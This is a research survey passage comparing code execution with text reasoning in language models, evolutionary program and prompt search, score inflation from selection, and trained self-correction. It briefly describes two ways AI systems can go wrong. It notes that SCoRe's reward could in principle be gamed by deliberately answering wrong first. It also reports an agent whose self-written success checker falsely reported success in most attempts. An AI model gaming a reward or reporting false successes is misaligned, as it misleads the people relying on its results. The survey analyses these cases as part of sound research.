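Tong and colleagues conclude that their main finding generally holds for frontier models. The GPT-5.4 results support this, although the gap is smaller. The Opus result is inconclusive because its execution score covers only 138 of 350 answers. If the missing answers count as wrong, execution drops from best to worst, as it also does for Grok.

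Even in the main experiment, 51% of the executed programs did not produce the right answer. Among the failures that the appendix classifies, 70% were wrong answers, which Python returned without reporting an error. Another 12% were runtime errors, 9% were syntax errors and 9% were timeouts. The mix varied by model. Timeouts caused 32% of Haiku's failures, and runtime errors caused 32% of Mixtral's.

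### How well current models simulate code

Newer reasoning models are much better at simulation. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs. In each case, the models had to predict the program's output for two inputs, one producing a short run and the other a longer one. They also had to predict the values of selected variables partway through a loop in the longer run and just after the loop ended.

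| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

One program has a loop that runs five times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one. A model may not need to follow every pass, because it can sometimes recognise the algorithm or find a formula for the result. That would help explain why final outputs were easier than intermediate values, but the tasks also differed in the code shown and the required answer format. Similarly, the long inputs changed the numbers and the path through the program, as well as the run length.

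The models still did poorly on some programs. On 30 inputs to one routine from a network-analysis library, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other models got none right.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model writes a correct program 90% of the time and its simulation gives the right answer for 3% of its wrong programs. Under the risk formula, execution would be about 6 points better than simulation at GPT-5.6 Sol's 7% error rate on short runs, and about 20 points better at its 23% error rate on long runs. The programs in the two studies are very different, so these results don't predict the advantage on Tong and colleagues' tasks, but they show how much the benefit of execution depends on the length of the computation.

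Simulation can be useful when running a program is slow or resource-intensive. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on step-by-step descriptions of real program runs, then used reinforcement learning to improve their predictions of outputs. The models could then simulate their own solutions to competitive programming problems and use the predictions to choose or fix a program.

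### Code is not always better

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, compared seven existing ways of getting models to use text or code. They tested six models on up to 14 tasks, all solvable by a suitable program. No method was best in every case. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates when the prompt required text, when it required code, and when the model could choose through OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which runs code and returns the result.

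| Task | Text only | Code only | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Finding letters in a word | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% | 54% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Blocksworld | 52% | 40% | 42% |
| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57% | 30% | 50% |
| Questions about dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |

The Game of 24 result is surprising because a short program can try every expression. When told to use code, the models often wrote programs that only calculated and checked a few guesses, which is textual reasoning in Python syntax. With a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, GPT-4o again answered every puzzle with code but solved 88% instead of 5%. The interpreter ran the programs equally well in both cases, so the difference comes from the programs GPT-4o wrote.

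Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones because they used code less. With Code Interpreter, GPT-3.5 solved 92% of the Game of 24 puzzles and GPT-4o-mini 62%, while GPT-4o answered every puzzle in text and solved only 18%. Both smaller models scored 100% on multiplication. GPT-4o used text for small numbers and code for very large ones, but it often chose text for medium-sized numbers and got them wrong. All its multiplication failures were text answers. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. GPT-3.5 did far worse than GPT-4o on dates and logical deduction with the same tool, so smaller models were not better in general.

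The best average result came from having a model answer once in text and once in code, then combine the two answers. This used about 3,700 tokens per problem, compared with about 700 for code alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

### When translation is the weak step

An interpreter can help only if the program represents the problem correctly. In one date question, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, 176 days have passed since then, and the task is to find the date one year before today. GPT-4o's text answer was correct, but its program left out the 176 days, so Python calculated the wrong date without raising an error.

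On that set of questions, text scored 88% and code 64%. Out of every 100 questions, code therefore got 36 wrong, and text must have got at least 24 of those right. The second term of the risk comparison becomes large in cases like this, where the calculation is easy and most of the difficulty is in understanding the question. Chen, Ma and colleagues had found the same weakness in questions about financial tables. Of 198 failures, 47% used wrong values, 33% had wrong logic and 15% had both.

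Other tasks are clear but hard to program. On the box-lifting task, GPT-4o wrote a program that never stopped, while its text answer was partly right. The overall result reversed with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 56% of these problems in text and 86% when told to use code.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that translating problems into code is still not trivial for reasoning models. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles. The models either solved each problem in text or wrote a program, using ordinary Python or constraints for the Z3 solver. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times. Even with these revisions, the four reasoning models did worse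 with code than with text in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task.

Most of the errors in meaning that the researchers examined were misstated constraints, such as treating a start time as an end time or writing 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver may find a valid plan for the wrong times, and then the revision step never starts. Accuracy also fell steeply as problems grew, even though the length of a translation only has to grow in proportion to the number of constraints. This may be because errors accumulate. If a model translated each constraint with 99% accuracy and errors were independent, it would correctly translate 90% of problems with ten constraints, but only 61% of those with 50.

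### Programs that contain an answer from the text

Reasoning models also make the routes harder to tell apart, because they can solve a problem in text before they write any code. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on four kinds of planning and logic problems. Although the models were prompted to leave the solving to the program, in their reasoning they tried out or ruled out possible values in 85% of attempts and reached a complete answer in 77% of attempts.

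Most programs then recomputed the answer from the constraints. About 9% of those that ran took some or all of the answer from the text, and 47 programs only printed an answer the model had already worked out. Running such a program adds nothing to the text reasoning, but a test that checks only the output would count it as a success for code whenever the answer is right.

When the text answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed that answer was correct, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that ran a search were. But 37 of those 84 still produced the same wrong answer as the text, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before it began writing either the text answer or the program.

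Warnings in the prompt reduced this solving in text by only about a quarter. Hiding the problem's values behind placeholders, and giving them to the program only when it ran, reduced it by 97%, because the model could no longer work out the answer in advance. Accuracy did not fall, so on these problems the programs evidently did not need answers worked out in text.

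## Systems that revise a program instead of an answer

In most of the loops described so far, the model revises its answer to one problem and starts from scratch on the next. The model can instead revise something reusable, such as a program or a written instruction, and a computer then scores it on many problems.

Suppose a model must colour 100 maps with as few colours as possible. It could colour each map in text, with a chance of error every time, or it could write one program that gives each region the first colour none of its neighbours has. Running the program on all 100 maps gives the total number of colours used. If the model then suggests starting with the regions that have the most neighbours, a second run shows whether the total falls. If it rises, the control program keeps the old version.

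### Writing the search once

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of this approach in *Thought of Search*. The model writes two short functions, and an ordinary search program does the rest. The successor function lists every position that one move can reach, and the goal test recognises a solution. For the Game of 24, they could look like this:

```python
def successors(numbers):
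    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i == j:
                continue
            rest = [x for k, x in enumerate(numbers) if k not in (i, j)]
            yield rest + [a - b]
            if b != 0:
                yield rest + [a / b]
            if i < j:
                yield rest + [a + b]
                yield rest + [a * b]

def is_goal(numbers):
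    return len(numbers) == 1 and abs(numbers[0] - 24) < 1e-6
```

The first function produces 36 positions from 4, 9, 10 and 13. One of them is 9, 13 and 6, which leads to 6 and 4, and then to 24. A search that called a language model to expand every position would need up to 685 calls per puzzle (1 for the start, 36 for the next level and 648 for the one after), or 68,500 for 100 puzzles. The program needs no further calls once the two functions exist.

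Katz and colleagues solved every problem in four test sets, including the Game of 24 and Blocksworld, with a few model calls per set. The methods they compared against, which call the model during the search, needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer problems. However, a person helped the model correct the functions it wrote, so the perfect scores reflect the work of both.

The search relies completely on these functions being correct. It may miss a solution if the successor function leaves out a legal move, or return an invalid plan if the function allows an illegal one. LLM-Modulo, by contrast, checks each plan after the model proposes it.

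### AlphaEvolve: edit, run, keep the better programs

For many problems, nobody knows what the best program looks like, but a computer can measure which of two programs is better. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve (2025) for such problems. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop:

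1. The control program picks one of the better programs from a database, along with a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the program.
3. A computer runs the new version, and the evaluator scores it.
4. If the new version is correct and ranks near the top, it enters the database. The loop returns to step 1.

A search that always edited the single best program could get stuck on small variations of it. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a varied collection of programs, for instance by running several separate populations or by saving the best one of each length.

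These systems use language to guide edits to the program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user's plain-language description becomes part of the model's prompt. The model can also explain why it expects a change to help, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. A mistaken idea wastes one evaluation, whereas in Self-Refine it can replace a correct answer.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and the previous record, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, was 49. Anyone can check that the new procedure is correct and count its multiplications.

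Designing the evaluator takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Is the elaborate search necessary?

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two much simpler searches. One samples many programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully and requests new ones. With equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built system in every setting.

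"At least one" makes this result sound stronger than it is, because a user has to choose a method before seeing the scores. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that the simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and its rival ShinkaEvolve in any area, and did worse in the three areas the paper examined. It proposes another simple search and reports that this one is competitive.

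How people set up the problem may matter more than the search method. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, changing the space of possible programs improved results, and simple and complex searches then found similar solutions.

### GEPA: improving a prompt from failed runs

A loop of this kind can also revise plain language. The system in *GEPA* (2025) improves the prompts of other AI systems. It runs the current prompt on some problems and records the reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A model then reads these records, describes what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which the system tests.

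GEPA draws on a group of prompts called the "Pareto frontier". A prompt belongs to this group unless another does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. A prompt that is mediocre on average but solves an unusual problem can therefore stay, and the model can combine its lesson with lessons from other prompts.

GEPA beat MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It also beat a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 runs. A likely reason is that a written record shows where a run went wrong, which a score alone does not. Written reflection is useful here because the system tests every lesson before relying on it.

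### English or Python for grid puzzles

The clearest case for evolving language instead of code comes from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes Berman's system, which evolved up to 500 Python functions per puzzle. It solved 53.6% of the puzzles in 2024, while ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports 14% for the same model alone. In 2025, Berman replaced the Python functions with English instructions, as described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The score rose to 79.6%, and the system scored 29.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time.

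In the English version, Grok-4 writes 30 candidate instructions. In further calls, it applies each one to the example inputs, and a program compares the resulting grids with the correct ones. If no instruction works perfectly, Grok-4 revises each of the best five separately, using grids with the wrong cells marked. If that fails too, it writes five more that combine the strengths of the best candidates.

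Berman switched to English because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often depend on context, and Python versions of them became long and brittle. A puzzle described in Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) shows the difficulty. In all three examples, a red line divides the grid and a pattern lies to its left. One test grid has a yellow line that doesn't span the full height of the grid, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a full-height red line can pass every example and fail both tests. An English instruction can refer to "the dividing line" and leave the model to recognise it.

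The rise from 53.6% to 79.6% doesn't show that English is better, because Berman also changed the model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok-4. Later results with Python make a large advantage for English unlikely:

| System | What it evolves | Model | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, 2024 | Python | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% |
| Pang, 2025 | Python | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 77.1% |
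| Berman, 2025 | English | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% |
| Berman, 2025 | English | Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% |
| Imbue, 2026 | Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 95.1% |

ARC Prize describes Pang's system as the Python counterpart of Berman's, except that it also builds a library of reusable functions. The 77.1% figure comes from an online summary by Kellogg (2025). With the same model, English scored only 2.5 points higher than Python.

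Imbue, an AI company, also tried evolving English rules alone, but saw no significant gain over Python, and the cost rose sharply. In its final system, the model first describes the rule in English and then writes the Python function. Correct output on the examples makes up 90% of a function's score. Another 7% comes from a model's judgement of whether the rule will also work on the test grids, and the remaining 3% is for simple code.

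This division of labour fits Tong and colleagues' finding that models often fail to work out in text the result of a correct program. A model has to carry out every English instruction, so a good rule can score poorly because the model executes it incorrectly.

Evolving Python programs raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 88.1% to 95.1% and raised the score of Kimi K2.5, an open model, from 12.1% to 34.0%. Imbue compared these results with the models' ordinary scores, not with scores from the same number of independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

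### Why the winning score is too high

A loop that keeps the best-scoring version also tends to keep lucky ones. If *K* prompts all have the same true accuracy *p*, and each answers *n* questions with independent errors, the highest score exceeds *p* on average by about

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here κ<sub>*K*</sub> is the average of the highest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. With *p* = 50%, the excess in percentage points is:

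| Questions | Best of 4 prompts | Best of 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.9 | 22.1 |
| 256 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

A loop could therefore show a gain of 13 points even if every prompt is equally good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The effect is smaller in a real loop because the prompts are tested on the same questions and lead to some of the same errors.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores when small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang tested the results on 600 separate questions. The final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 of them, and 1 to 5 when it used 256. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests to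 classify, the score on the 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate questions fell by 0.6.

They also ran GEPA with 16 validation questions, which it uses to choose the final prompt:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
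| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

These figures don't contradict GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets. On TREC, half of the apparent improvement was real. With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most three points, but GEPA's prompts were no better. Testing each candidate used more of the budget, so GEPA could try far fewer.

Stricter rules for accepting a revision did not improve complete runs either. A more useful precaution is to score the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. This removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

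The winner's curse arises when the score is an estimate of future performance. It doesn't affect AlphaEvolve's matrix result, because 48 multiplications is an exact count for a procedure that works on every pair of matrices.

### Learning, or more attempts

Luck can also make an agent appear to learn when it has only had more tries. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write robot control programs, cites *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) as showing that much apparent self-improvement is "lucky resampling". But the cited paper compares how well different models write updates to an agent's harness (here, its prompts, skills and notes) and how much different models benefit from them. It doesn't compare those updates with resampling.

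Its results include a small example of lucky selection, though. Lin and colleagues define a model's benefit as its largest gain from three sets of updates, each written by a different model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 were −1.0, 2.4 and −0.6 points. The reported benefit is 2.4, but the average is 0.3. Selection can't explain the gain for Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 20.7% to between 37.8% and 40.0% with all three sets of updates.

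Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave each method five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows average success rates for three models.

| Method | No tests available | Solved at least once, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
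| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising the harness between attempts | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Without tests, the model had to choose among its five independent attempts, and this still beat revising the harness. With tests, harness revision again solved fewer tasks than plain resampling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, 82.0% against 69.7%, but 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt with the revised harness, and a fairer comparison gives a gap of three points. The best method with tests let the model read its last attempt and the result, so revising a solution was worthwhile when the model had outside feedback.

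They also developed a harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to select the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. Average accuracy was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness. With so few test tasks, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

Harness revision did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Agents could revise their harness while playing, and they wrote tools such as one that compares successive screens. With the same number of actions, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Games like these give frequent feedback, and a tool written early can help for the rest of the game.

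### What a library of skills adds

Wang, Li and colleagues separated the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts. Agents wrote control programs for simulated robots, and some could save code and notes in a library for later tasks. The table shows success rates on RoboLab, the hardest set of tasks. The first two columns are for agents with the same total time but no library.

| Model | Best of three short sessions | One long session | One long session with its library |
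|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

The longer session and the library both helped Opus and Kimi. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with three fresh starts, and its own library made its results worse. But it reached 60.6% with the library Opus wrote, so the quality of the saved material matters.

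Much of the apparent progress with a library is luck. Wang, Li and colleagues took cases that a model had failed completely in two runs without a library. The model had some success in 32.5% of these cases when it was given a library, and in 22.5% when it was run a third time without one. About 70% of the successes with a library would therefore have happened anyway, and the library accounts for the remaining ten percentage points or so.

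Gains from saved experience can also depend on the order of the tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested agents that keep written notes and found that an expected gain of 1.5% became a loss of 4.5% when the tasks came in random order.

Skill libraries also preserve mistakes. In one of the robot experiments, an Opus agent practised without an outside judge and wrote its own program to detect success. The program reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent had saved its faulty conclusion as a fact, which carried over to every later session. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

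## Trained self-correction and tool use in current models

Prompting and the loops that revise a program or an instruction don't change a model's weights. Training can teach a model to revise its answers or use an interpreter, so some of the failures described above may be limits of prompting rather than of language models. But training doesn't remove every limit. Fine-tuning, for example, barely improved accuracy on long permutation puzzles.

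### Why imitating corrections fails

One way to teach self-correction is to train a model on examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The model answered each problem and then revised its answer without feedback on whether the first was correct.

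STaR and Pair-SFT build their training examples differently. STaR keeps the model's own revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one, while Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a separate right answer to the same problem. The table also includes SCoRe, the method the paper developed instead. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all problems.

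| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR, plus examples that keep a right answer | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples that keep a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

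In the plain STaR training examples, the first answer is always wrong, so the model never learned to keep a correct answer. Adding examples in which a correct first answer stays correct led the model to change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected fewer wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, adding such examples stopped both kinds of change entirely.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes the mistakes the model makes. During Pair-SFT training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes.

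### SCoRe: two stages of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes both its first answer and its revision during training, so it practises on its current mistakes. This alone did not prevent collapse. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, because a model that answers correctly the first time and repeats that answer does as well on the training problems as one that corrects a mistake.

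SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

1. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can earn more only by revising better.
2. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them.

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

$$\alpha\,(R_2-R_1)$$

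where α is a constant, ideally greater than 1. With α = 2, the rewards would be:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns less reward than failing to correct a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer earns the highest total reward, so a model could in principle earn more by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus.

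### What SCoRe's gains measure

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. They measure self-correction as the accuracy of the second answer minus that of the first. On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of the 15.6-point gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. On HumanEval, where they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

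SCoRe's second answer on MATH was 2.6 points more accurate than the single answer of a model trained only to answer once, which scored 61.8%, but it took an extra call. Revision also improved accuracy more than resampling did when both used 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once, and voting on the revisions raised it by 10.5.

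SCoRe showed that a model can learn to improve its reasoning by revising it without outside feedback at the time of use, although training required the correct answers. The models tested are now old, and they were trained for only one round of revision.

### Reasoning models find more errors

Reasoning models also do better at locating mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test by Tyen and colleagues in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a chain of thought. The table shows how often four models found it.

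| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's poor results were therefore not a fixed limit of language models. The two Qwen versions, the closest comparison, show that reasoning training explains only part of the improvement. It helped greatly with brackets, deduction and sorting, but hardly at all with arithmetic and swapped objects, where the ordinary Qwen version was already far ahead of GPT-4.

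### Repairing an inserted error

A model can also correct a mistake unprompted while it is still writing. To measure this, researchers stop a model partway through its solution, insert an error, and let it continue as if it had written the error itself.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution and another model alter them. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote that this contradicted the problem and changed it back. Most attempts at repair were less successful. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

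| Model | Undisturbed | After an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

QwQ's accuracy fell further, to 24.0%, when another model wrote the beginning of the solution. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ checks its work only when the preceding text is in its own style.

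Von Recum and colleagues found much better recovery in nine open reasoning models. They interrupted each reasoning chain at one of five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. On nearly every problem, most of the eight continuations they sampled still reached the right answer. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps with some reasoning between them. However, the test included only problems that every model had already solved, so a model only had to return to a solution it was able to find.

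Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "let me check". Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most of the changes. It fell to about 7% when another model had rephrased the reasoning in a more confident style without changing its content. This rephrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than the inserted errors did. Adding "Wait" by hand after a change helped most when the inserted text began a different problem early in the chain, where the gain on logic tasks was 20.5 points. For the other changes, the average gain was at most about three points.

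A model that reaches the right answer after an inserted error may not have corrected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model fixes the error in writing, which happened in 27% of the altered continuations, from cases where it reaches the right answer as if the error were not there. In the latter cases, the written step did not determine the answer.

### How a model's own errors differ

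An inserted error is often something the model would be unlikely to write. It may clash with the question or the surrounding text, which makes it easier to notice. A model's own error was a likely continuation when the model wrote it, and whatever made it likely may also make it harder for the model to notice when checking.

The position of an error matters too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer and measured how often the model still reached the right result. He defines the "blind spot" as

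$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Appending "Wait" to the erroneous text reduced the blind spot of the non-reasoning models by 89.3%, so they could evidently fix many of these errors but did not attempt to without the prompt.

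Tsui traces this to training data, because ordinary fine-tuning examples almost never contain a correction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 solutions that included corrections, mostly in subjects other than mathematics, reduced its blind spot on mathematical problems by 76%.

Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, but when the same models saw these errors presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The sample excluded errors that the models had fixed themselves, so the remaining ones were probably harder than average to catch. Even so, changing who appears to have written the text would have helped with only a few of them.

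In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) directly compared inserted and natural errors. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudokus. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The trained models then had to continue solutions that ended either in an inserted error or in an error made by the same base model after training on clean solutions.

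| Model and task | Recognised, inserted errors | Recognised, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. It repeated the wrong step in a quarter of its failures.

For multiplication, 10,000 samples from the program that inserted errors included at least 95% of the natural errors, digit for digit, so unrealistic errors were not the cause. The inserted and natural errors differed in where they occurred. A model makes errors at points where its own calculation favours the wrong result, and it may well favour that result again when it checks. Larger models might generalise better, but the finding agrees with SCoRe's and is a good reason to train models on mistakes they are currently making.

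### AREX-2: learning from long improvement runs

Imitation can work better when an outside score shows the model whether a revision helped. In *AREX-2*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on records of other agents spending hours improving a solution. A teacher model turned software repositories and programming contest problems into tasks, each with a program that scores solutions. An agent then worked on each task for many rounds and saw its score after each round.

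The researchers kept a run if its final score was high and it broke no rules, even if many rounds had failed. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on these runs and on older examples of web research. The failures stayed in the training text, but the model learned to reproduce only the steps that came after a failure and made progress.

The agent's gains continued over more rounds. On Frontier-CS, a set of 188 programming problems with graded scores, AREX-2 averaged 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five, including a gain of 2.2 points in the final hour. But this measure records the best score so far on each problem, so it can't fall, and unrelated retries would also make it rise. The stronger evidence is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. However, AREX-2 ran with its developers' own optimised harness, and the comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen model.

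A test on MLE-bench Lite does include it. This benchmark measures how often an agent would have won a medal in past machine learning competitions. "Skills" here are short documents in the prompt that explain useful methods.

| Model | Skills in the prompt | Rounds | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | Standard | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General | Standard | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General and task-specific | More | 68.2% |
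| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Standard | 75.8% |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | More | 81.8% |

With the same skills and rounds, training added 13.6 points. Without training, skills and extra rounds together added 39.4 points. More rounds gave AREX-2 another six points, but the test did not vary the number of rounds alone for the untrained model, so it can't show whether training made extra rounds more useful.

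AREX-2 also improved without a score. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as the average number of model calls increased from 47 to 143. The agent decided whether to accept an answer, refine it or start again. This was not intrinsic self-correction in the usual sense, since every search could bring in relevant new facts.

### Training a model to call an interpreter

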